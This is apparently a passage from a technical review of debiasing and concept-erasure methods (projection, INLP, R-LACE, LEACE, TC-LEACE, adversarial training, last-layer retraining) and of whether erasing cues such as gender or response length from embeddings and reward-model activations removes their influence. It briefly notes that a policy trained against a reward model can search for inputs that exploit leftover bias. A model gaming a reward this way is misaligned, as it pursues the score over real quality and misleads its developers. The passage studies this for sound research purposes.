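where w⊥ is what remains of w after subtracting its projection. Debiasing deletes the first part. For two occupations with the average projection of 0.08, that part is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. Deleting it hardly changes which words are close to which. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which were also female-biased. As Gonen and Goldberg explain, the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

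Debiasing can remove a larger part of the similarity between two words. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", and after debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the occupations closest to "softball". They acknowledge that indirect bias is hard to measure because nobody knows how much of such a similarity is truly due to gender.

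The same difficulty affects the recovery tests. The most female-biased words in the Google News embedding included "bra" and "breastfeeding". To preserve their meanings, an embedding would have to keep these words near each other and far from "knee surgery", which was on the male list. The tests therefore recover some ordinary meaning, and a perfect score of 50% may not be a sensible goal.

### Methods built to pass the recovery tests

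Wang and colleagues later suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction, so their method removes one more direction before the usual projection. They test candidate directions and keep the one that lowers clustering accuracy the most. On GloVe, accuracy fell to 55.5%, but the association between gender and career or family fell only from 1.81 to 1.53 and remained significant.

*MDR Cluster-Debias* (Du and Joseph, 2020) re-embeds the vectors to straighten out curved structure, then removes the main direction of variation among the 2,000 words nearest to "he" and "she". This lowered clustering accuracy to 55.6% and the nonlinear classifier's accuracy to 51.8%, but the career and family association again stayed significant. The new embedding also did worse at classifying movie reviews as positive or negative on one dataset, where accuracy fell from 80.9% to 68.5%, although it did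 about as well as before on another.

In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) trained an embedding against a second network whose task was to predict each word's gender projection. Clustering accuracy was 66%, compared with 88.9% for the projection method on the same text, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. The text has a vocabulary of only 1,312 words, so this is weak evidence about embeddings of a realistic size.

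### Does bias inside an embedding predict harm?

An embedding has an effect only through the applications built on it. The usual test application is coreference resolution, or working out which noun a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias dataset is used to compare accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype, such as a physician who is "he", with accuracy on the same sentences with the pronoun swapped. Zhao and colleagues measured a gap of 30.2 points with ordinary GloVe, 20.5 with GN-GloVe and 15.7 with the projection method. The projection method roughly halved the gap, although Gonen and Goldberg call this kind of debiasing superficial.

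The clustering test also did not predict which embedding would do best. Du and Joseph measured a gap of 20.5 points before debiasing. One of their debiased embeddings had a clustering accuracy of 53%, close to the ideal of 50%, but its gap was still 18.4 points. The embedding with the smallest gap, 13.6 points, had a clustering accuracy of 91.5%.

In a different application, the projection method made bias worse. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a classifier to identify people's occupations from their biographies, and measured how much its rate of correct identification differed between women and men. The average gap was 0.091 with ordinary vectors and 0.119 with debiased ones. The method leaves words like "he" and "she" alone and removes the gender component from the neutral words, which make up about 95%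 of a biography. The neutral words had been adding noise, and removing it made gender easier for the classifier to detect from the gendered words. When Prost and colleagues debiased every word, including the pronouns, the gap fell to 0.069 with almost no loss of accuracy.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in word embeddings correlates with bias in the systems that use them. They adjusted embeddings to be more or less biased, measured the bias of each with WEAT, and trained systems for coreference and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. No correlation held across tasks, languages and embedding algorithms, and some were negative. They left out projection methods, which they expected to change WEAT scores without changing bias in applications. The coreference results contradict that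 expectation, but *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) supports it for toxicity classification, where debiased embeddings barely reduced bias.

Part of the missing correlation came from a mismatch between the tests. Katô and Miyao (2024) point out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the WEAT word lists cover topics such as math and art, while WinoBias, a coreference test, covers occupations. When they took the WEAT words from WinoBias, the correlation rose from about zero to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, matching the words did not help much, and the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Even for coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 10 points.

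The choice of data matters for language models too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure used a different dataset from the application. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews later work in which internal bias scores changed but behavior did not.

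Recoverable information may therefore do no harm, and sometimes it is less recoverable than it looks. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, recovered writers' demographic attributes from the internal vectors of text classifiers, even after training meant to remove them. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, found that the classifier used to recover the attributes did poorly on new samples, even from the same domain, so it had relied on quirks of the original sample. This objection doesn't apply to Gonen and Goldberg's clustering experiment, because k-means wasn't given the labels, but it is a good reason to test any trained probe on newly collected data.

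### A test that the edit was not built to pass

Someone verifying a debiased model should use a test that the edit was not built to pass. If the edit subtracts the projection on g, then measuring a projection of zero afterward shows only that the code ran correctly. The verifier can list every quantity that the method set to zero, penalized in training or used to choose between versions, and then look for bias using measures that are not on the list.

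Whether a test is independent depends on the debiasing method. Clustering was an independent test of the projection method in 2019, but not of the method of Wang and colleagues, who used clustering to choose what to remove. Coreference results are better evidence for their method. It reduced the gap on the harder type of sentence from 29.0 points to 7.7, while ordinary projection reduced it to 19.7. By the same reasoning, a low correlation with length is weak evidence that a reward model has lost its bias if it was trained with a correlation penalty, and so is a failed two-layer probe if the model was trained against a two-layer classifier.

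An independent test must also measure what is being claimed. The recovery tests show that a cue is still encoded, while the coreference and biography tests each show how it affects one application.

The same algebra applies directly to reward models. Subtracting a hidden state's component along a length direction p makes that component zero, but it can leave other features that vary with length, such as headings or hedging. *Null It Out* (2020) and later erasure methods therefore remove more than one fixed direction. A new reward head trained on debiased activations can learn to use whatever is still recoverable, just as a classifier trained on a debiased embedding can.

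The size of these effects does not carry over to reward models. These embeddings give a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas a reward model's hidden state depends on the whole prompt and response, and Katô and Miyao warn that their results don't apply directly to large language models. A finished reward model is also easier to check in one respect, because it outputs a score, and a verifier can test whether that score depends on length without training an application first. However, none of these experiments had an optimizer searching for inputs that exploit the remaining bias, as a policy does when it trains against a reward model.

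## What erasing a concept from activations does and does not guarantee

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a given class of probes can no longer predict a concept from them. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a gender direction built from ten pairs of words. Later methods use labeled examples to find what to remove. One of them, LEACE, provably leaves activations that don't help linear probes predict the concept. Because the usual reward head is also linear, the proof guarantees that responses with and without the cue get the same average reward on the data the developer used to fit the edit. The cue can still affect individual rewards, and nonlinear probes can often still detect it.

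### Three ways to defeat a linear probe

*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the cue from hidden states and then projects out the direction the classifier used. A new classifier trained on the edited states may still predict the cue using another direction, so the developer repeats both steps until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common class. After 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

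Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for the whole projection at once. Their method, R-LACE, solves

min over θ, max over P, of Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, θ · Phᵢ),

where yᵢ records whether example i has the cue, θ holds the weights of a linear classifier, and P is a projection that deletes k directions. Training alternates between changing θ to predict the cue better and changing P to make the prediction worse. Searching over projections is hard because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE allows such mixtures during the search, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

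Deleting one direction with R-LACE brought a linear classifier's accuracy on GloVe vectors close to 50%, while accuracy was still above chance after INLP deleted 20. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested short biographies encoded with the language model BERT. A linear classifier could predict the person's gender from the BERT vectors with 99.3% accuracy. R-LACE reduced this to 52.5% by deleting one direction, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP needed to delete about 100 directions for a similar reduction, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%.

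INLP deletes more than it needs to because its classifiers' weights are usually not parallel to δ, the average hidden state with the cue minus the average without it. A good classifier gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot for other reasons. Deleting the direction of its weights therefore leaves part of δ behind, and the next classifier detects it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes deleting δ itself. This single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other vectors less. The length direction that Fein and colleagues project out of a reward model's last hidden state is also a difference of averages.

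Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the smallest edit that defeats linear probes, measured by the average squared change in the hidden states. For a cue that is either present or absent, their formula amounts to

h ← h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the average of all hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The fraction estimates how strongly h shows the cue, and the edit subtracts that multiple of δ. The developer only has to compute averages and covariances. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, a concept with 18 categories, from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier still did better than chance.

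The covariance matrix helps LEACE preserve other information. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, q and q + c, where q is the quality of the response and c is independent of q, equal to 1 with the cue and −1 without it. The reward head reads only the second coordinate. The average hidden states with and without the cue differ only in that coordinate, so projecting out δ sets it to zero, and the reward loses quality along with the cue. LEACE uses the first coordinate to separate quality from the cue in the second, so it subtracts only c and the reward becomes q.

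### The theorem and what it gives a reward model

Belrose and colleagues prove that two conditions are equivalent for any cue with a fixed set of possible values, provided that each value has nonzero probability and the hidden states have a finite average:

1. The average hidden state is the same for every value of the cue.
2. For every nonnegative convex loss, no linear predictor b + Wh of the cue has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

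The second condition is the definition of linear guardedness. A loss is convex if its value at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of its values at those predictions. The usual losses for training classifiers are convex.

The first condition implies the second because averaging any linear predictor's predictions over examples with the same cue value cannot raise the expected loss, which is convex. Since the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a group equals its prediction at the group's average hidden state. If the groups have the same average hidden state, their average predictions are also the same, so a constant does at least as well as the original predictor. Conversely, if the average hidden states differ, adding a small weight in the right direction to the best constant predictor always lowers the standard cross-entropy loss.

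A reward model with a linear head computes r = w · h + b. If the average hidden states are equal, then

E[r | cue] = w · E[h | cue] + b = w · E[h | no cue] + b = E[r | no cue].

The guarantee holds for every head w, including one that the developer retrains on the edited states. Subtracting a fitted length term from the final scores corrects only the head that produced them.

The derivation requires the edited hidden state to go straight into the linear head. If the developer edits an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers between it and the head may still recover the cue. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise feeding linearly erased vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. Belrose and colleagues tried erasing a concept at every layer in turn. They leave open whether a model trained with this erasure in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

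For a numerical cue, such as word count, the LEACE proof covers only squared-error loss. In that case, LEACE ensures that every linear reward has zero covariance with word count on the fitting data. Like a correlation penalty, this rules out only linear relations between reward and word count.

The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the averages. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to photographs of faces that four image models had turned into vectors. They measured recovery of the erased attribute by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random example with the attribute above a random example without it, so chance is 0.5. On the fitting data, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 for all 85 pairs of attributes, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged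 between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

The linear leak was small because the fitting set was large. He and colleagues show that the squared difference in averages that remains on new data grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. They had 768 dimensions and roughly 93,000 photographs, a ratio of about 0.008. A developer who erases a cue from a 4,096-dimensional hidden state with 2,000 labeled responses has a ratio of about 2 and should expect a much larger remaining difference.

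### Equal averages can hide a cue

The following illustration has four equally likely hidden states with two coordinates each. The reward is the sum of the coordinates.

| Hidden state (x₁, x₂) | Cue | Product x₁x₂ | Reward x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | present | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | present | 1 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | absent | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | absent | −1 | 0 |

The average hidden state is (0, 0) both with and without the cue, so δ is zero and LEACE changes nothing. The average reward is also zero in both groups, so the cue and the reward are uncorrelated. But the product of the two coordinates perfectly predicts whether the cue is present, so a probe that can multiply them will detect it.

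Even a linear rule does better than chance. The rule "the cue is present if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" is right for three of the four states. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A linear probe trained with a standard loss would learn zero weights and fail to detect the cue.

The reward also uses the cue. If x₁ is 1, adding the cue by flipping x₂ raises the reward from 0 to 2. If x₁ is −1, adding the cue lowers the reward from 0 to −2. These effects cancel in the average, but best-of-N selection keeps only the highest reward. It picks a response with the cue whenever the sample contains (1, 1), or when every response is (−1, −1). The probability of this is

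1 − (3/4)^N + (1/4)^N,

which is 50% for N = 1, 68.75% for N = 4 and 99% for N = 16. If the four kinds of response are equally good, quality does not improve at all. Reinforcement learning moves in the same direction. With β at 1, the optimal policy shows the cue 79% of the time.

A linear head therefore doesn't make linear erasure sufficient. Selection depends on the highest rewards, and the theorem only controls the averages.

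### When the cue is correlated with quality

Equal averages can also be the wrong target. Suppose 80% of long responses are good, compared with 20% of short ones, and half of all responses are long. The hidden state records only quality and length. The reward head gives 1 point to a good response and 0 to a bad one, and ignores length. The last column of this made-up example shows what happens when a developer uses LEACE to erase length.

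| Response | Share of its length group | Reward before | Reward after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, long | 80% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Bad, long | 20% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Good, short | 20% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Bad, short | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

Before the edit, long responses averaged 0.8 points and short ones 0.2. Both groups now average 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. But the reward model, which did not use length before, now scores a long response 0.6 points lower than an equally good short one. A good long response used to beat a bad short one by 1 point. The gap is now 0.4, so a little noise in the rewards could reverse the order. Fein and colleagues found the same kind of error in recent reward models, which penalized wordy solutions.

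He and colleagues prove that if a cue is associated with quality, no edit can simultaneously give responses with and without the cue the same average activations, preserve a linear signal of quality, and hide the cue from linear probes among equally good responses. The proof applies to any two associated yes-or-no labels. Their main test used chest X-rays, where the label to preserve was a collapsed lung and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

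After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Most of the loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one, and treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones. The tube could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis, where the AUROC fell only from 0.870 to 0.771. After a cruder edit, which regresses the vectors on the cue and subtracts the fitted part, a small neural network detected the tube within a diagnosis better than it had before any edit.

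He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalizes the averages separately for each diagnosis. With TC-LEACE, the linear classifier's AUROC was 0.865, and the tube was no easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than after LEACE (0.767). In the made-up example, TC-LEACE would delete length from the hidden state and leave the rewards at 1 and 0, which meets Fein and colleagues' target of no length effect at equal correctness. Long responses would still average 0.8 points and short ones 0.2, so a developer who checked only the correlation between length and reward on the audit set would reject the better reward model.

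TC-LEACE needs labels for both quality and the cue, and enough examples of every combination. Each test split of the X-rays had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. TC-LEACE also helps mainly when the cue and quality are strongly associated. Across the 85 pairs of face attributes, most of them weakly associated, its advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Length may be moderately associated with quality. If the labels in Singhal and colleagues' three preference datasets tracked quality, and the example had the same modest association between length and quality, LEACE would take 0.11 to 0.26 points off long responses instead of 0.6.

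*Null It Out* had already noted that gender can be undetectable across a dataset of biographies as a whole but still detectable among the nurses in it. Its version of INLP for classification therefore trains each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the whole dataset at once, then compared how often a profession classifier was correct for women and for men. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Like any linear classifier on the erased vectors, the refitted one gave women and men the same average scores across the fitting data, but its scores differed within professions, which the theorem does not cover.

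*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents another method, SPLINCE, which maintains linear guardedness while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task label. Earlier attempts to retain more task information had given up guardedness. He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in the X-ray experiment when linear classifiers were retrained after the edit. In theory, the two methods give identical predictions if that retraining is unregularized and reaches its optimum. SPLINCE could matter more for a reward model whose developer keeps the original head. It still equalizes the average hidden states across values of the cue, so the conflict that He and colleagues describe remains.

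### Collateral damage from probes

Methods that rely on a trained probe have a further problem, because the probe may not isolate the cue. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can put weight on the main-task features even in a favorable case, where separate coordinates hold the cue and the task features, and the cue's coordinates alone identify it perfectly. This can happen because a standard linear classifier maximizes the margin between its boundary and the nearest examples. If the task features happen to predict the cue for those examples, using them widens the margin.

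A small calculation shows the effect on a reward model. Let m be quality and p the cue, which is 1 when present and −1 when absent, and let the reward be m alone. A probe for the cue learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), with some of its weight on quality. The first INLP step subtracts the component along this direction, and the quality coordinate becomes

m − 0.6(0.6m + 0.8p) = 0.64m − 0.48p.

The reward head uses this coordinate, so adding the cue now lowers a response's score by 0.96 points, which it did not do before the edit. Later steps cannot undo the mixing, and Kumar and colleagues prove that enough steps can destroy all the information in the hidden state.

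Their experiments covered natural language inference, sentiment, detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, and a synthetic task. The more strongly the concept correlated with the main task, the more task information INLP removed, and eventually the main classifier was guessing at random. When they started with a classifier that did not use the concept, INLP made it either use the concept or lose accuracy, whatever the correlation.

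If a reward model gets worse after a developer erases a cue, it did not necessarily rely on that cue, because the edit may have removed something else. Belrose and colleagues compared two erasers by removing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL, although both guarantee linear guardedness. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A developer who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

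### Recovery by nonlinear probes

Linear erasure does not guarantee that nonlinear probes can't recover the concept, and they usually can. After the 35 rounds of INLP that left a linear classifier at chance on GloVe, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender bias with 85.0% accuracy. After R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy.

Adversarial training is meant to remove nonlinear information as well. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, and a second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the first network's hidden state. The race labels were inferred from dialect and location. Each update to the first network was chosen to improve its sentiment predictions and worsen the adversary's. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, and chance was 50%.

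They then froze the network and trained a new classifier on the same data, with the same architecture as the adversary. Its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 64.5% when the network had been trained without an adversary. On the mention-detection task, the new classifier reached 63.1%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy for the sentiment network was 59.7%, though Barrett and colleagues later found that such classifiers did poorly on new samples. Larger adversaries did not help on the sentiment task. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task.

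Ravfogel and colleagues got a more extreme result with BERT. They trained it to predict professions from biographies, against an adversary that predicted gender. The adversary's accuracy ended up close to chance, but new classifiers then recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy, whether the adversary had been linear or not. When BERT was trained without an adversary, classifiers recovered gender with 96.9% accuracy.

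When an adversary's accuracy is at chance, this shows only that the model has learned to defeat that adversary. The model can move the information to where the adversary doesn't detect it, and a new classifier trained from scratch can find it there. DIR also trains a reward model against a classifier, so it can fail in the same way.

Linear erasure can also be extended to a longer list of features. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors by implicitly comparing many features computed from them, such as products of pairs of coordinates. In the four-state illustration, a kernel with such products would include x₁x₂ and expose the cue. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) ran the R-LACE game on kernel features, then trained a network to make the corresponding edit to the original vectors. They tested the method on gender in GloVe, where every kernel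 classifier was more than 99% accurate before the edit.

When the same polynomial kernel was used both to erase gender and to test for it, accuracy in predicting gender fell to 59%. A polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% regardless of which kernel was used for erasure. Removing one set of features evidently leaves others that reveal the cue just as well.

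A probe can also score at chance when the erasure has failed. In one experiment in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), neural networks with two hidden layers predicted an attribute no better than chance after an edit, while a kernel classifier recovered it with about 80% accuracy. After a further step reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the kernel classifier. The information was already there before that step, in a form the networks could not learn to use. A probe at chance may therefore mean that the cue is gone or that training the probe failed, so developers should try several kinds of probe.

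### Could erasure be perfect?

To keep every probe from detecting a cue, an edit must make the whole distribution of hidden states, not just its average, the same with and without the cue. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* warns that shuffling examples from the two groups together is not enough, because a probe might reverse the shuffle. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes a similar objection to earlier methods that edit vectors with reversible functions, which lose no information. Training only brings these functions close to being irreversible. The paper concludes that the nonlinear problem remains largely open.

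Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept without damaging other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case a hidden state could contain the concept in encrypted form.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses information theory to derive how much of the original information can survive when nothing about the concept remains. It also derives the conditions that the data and the edit must meet to reach that limit. In experiments, its edits reached the theoretical bounds and did better than existing methods on several datasets, including vectors from GPT-4.

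Even perfect erasure would not ensure that a reward model ignores the cue. He et al. give an example with two independent coin flips, which can be adapted to rewards. Suppose that half of responses are good and half are long, independently of each other. After erasure, the hidden state contains a single number, which is 1 if the response is good or long but not both, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can learn anything about length from this number alone, because it is 1 for half of the long responses and half of the short ones. But if the reward equals this number, a short response always scores higher than a long one when both are good, and lower when both are bad.

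That reward would be useless because it doesn't favor good responses overall. But He and colleagues prove that a useful reward can have the same flaw. When quality and length are correlated, any reward that is completely independent of length but still carries information about quality must depend on length among equally good responses.

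## What shortcut-learning experiments show about encoding, use and substitution

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Researchers have studied shortcuts mainly in classifiers, where they can control which cues predict the label. Their experiments show that a model can encode a cue without using it, and that suppressing one shortcut can lead to new errors from another.

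The definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures from the same source as the training data can't show which of these rules a network has learned, however many pictures are used.

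*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

### Why networks learn the easy feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In one of the paper's datasets, each of 50 features predicted the label perfectly. One feature needed a single piece and the other 49 needed four each. The trained networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others made no difference. The networks could learn the harder features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple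 one was removed.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another dataset, it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every harder feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95%.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for a small network and two useful features. The first feature is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The second is 0 in one class and either 1 or −1 in the other. Training quickly puts weight on the first feature and barely changes the weights on the second. A likely reason is that the second feature averages zero in both classes, so a small weight on it barely lowers the loss early in training. By the time the network could learn to use it, the first feature already fits the labels.

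Length is easier for a reward model to learn than the soundness of an argument. This fits the finding by Singhal and colleagues that reward models rely on length when they fail to learn anything harder. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models also tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

### A cue can stay encoded and go unused

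Networks may encode the harder features even when those features don't affect their output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land and water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, leaving only 240 mismatched. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

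Kirichenko and colleagues tested bird classifiers on ordinary test images and on versions with plain gray backgrounds. A network with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the gray ones. A second network, trained only on images in which the bird matched its background, got 38.4% and 94%. It had learned to recognize the birds almost as well as a network trained only on gray backgrounds, which got 95.5%, but it often relied on the background instead when one was present.

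They found a similar result on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Yet for two of the three kinds of harder picture, a linear classifier trained on the networks' internal features could still identify the picture accurately. Poor performance therefore doesn't prove that information is missing. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) makes the same point about networks that fail when a researcher masks part of their input, since a different final layer might still recover the necessary information.

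In deep feature reweighting (DFR), the developer keeps all of the trained network except its last layer, then trains a new last layer on a small dataset in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on four tasks.

| Task | Spurious cue | Worst group, before | After | Average, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
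| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because the averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

DFR leaves the background encoded in the model's features. The old last layer was linear and its output depended on the background, so the features feeding it must have carried information about the background that a linear probe could read. Retraining the last layer does not change those features, so a probe would give the same result before and after, even though retraining removed most of the background's effect on the worst group. The equivalent for a reward model would be to keep the hidden state h and retrain the head w on balanced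 comparisons. Even the projection that Fein and colleagues apply to the last hidden state leaves length encoded in the earlier layers.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always remove a cue's influence. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard image classifier classified it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the classifier's last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on such images reached 81.4%.

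DFR also requires that the network has already learned the harder feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports that, for a network pretrained on a large image collection, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four planted cues, retraining the last layer gave 19.0% and retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. Reward models start from pretrained language models, so they are probably closer to the first case, at least for qualities that the language model already represents.

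### Debiasing can make a cue easier to read

Last-layer retraining leaves the encoding of a cue unchanged, but other debiasing methods can strengthen it, as Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They studied BERT on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When every word of the second sentence appears in the first, the second usually follows, so classifiers learn word overlap as a shortcut. They also learn that words like "not" signal a contradiction.

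The debiasing methods in the study train a weak model to capture the shortcut and use it to guide the main model. One is the product of experts, which *Loose lips sink ships* applies to length in reward models. Another, debiased focal loss, gives each training example the loss

−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models assign to the correct label. With γ at 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01. If the weak model gives the correct label only 20%, the weight is 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

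Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes to detect the cue from BERT's summary of each sentence pair. They also measured compression, because many probes were already more than 90% accurate. Compression is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with a probe that learns as it goes. A compression of 1 means the probe doesn't help. At 3.2, each yes-or-no label takes 0.31 bits instead of 1, and at 4.9 it takes 0.20.

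They measured use of the shortcut separately, with sentence pairs from the HANS test set in which the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow from the first. A subsequence is a stricter form of overlap, where the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first. The table gives results for one version of each method.

| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS accuracy |
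|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

All eight debiased models trained on this dataset, MNLI, relied less on both forms of overlap, yet the probes could extract both more easily. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression. Nine other linguistic properties were about as easy to extract as before, so debiasing had not made all information easier to extract.

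A plausible explanation is that a model has to detect overlap to handle it correctly. If the training loss emphasizes pairs in which overlap is misleading, the model can reduce that loss by detecting overlap and then relying more on meaning. Mendelson and Belinkov note that the extra information isn't necessarily bad.

The effect is common but not universal. Across seven combinations of cue and dataset, the correlation between improved robustness and compression was positive in six, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. Each correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only six to eight models. The exception was negation on MNLI, where compression rose even in some models that became no more robust. On SNLI, two models became more robust while overlap became harder to read. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also found that existing methods made several cues easier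 to read, but its own method, DCT, made them harder to read on all three datasets tested.

A verifier who finds length in a debiased reward model's activations therefore hasn't shown that debiasing failed, even if the probe works better than before. To show that the model uses length, the verifier has to change something and see whether the output changes. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) does this with language models by shifting their activations along a direction associated with a bias. Shifting one way produced more biased answers and shifting the other way produced fewer, so these models did use what the direction encoded. Correcting a bias with another bias's direction had some effect, but always less than using its own direction.

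### Suppressing one shortcut can make another do more damage

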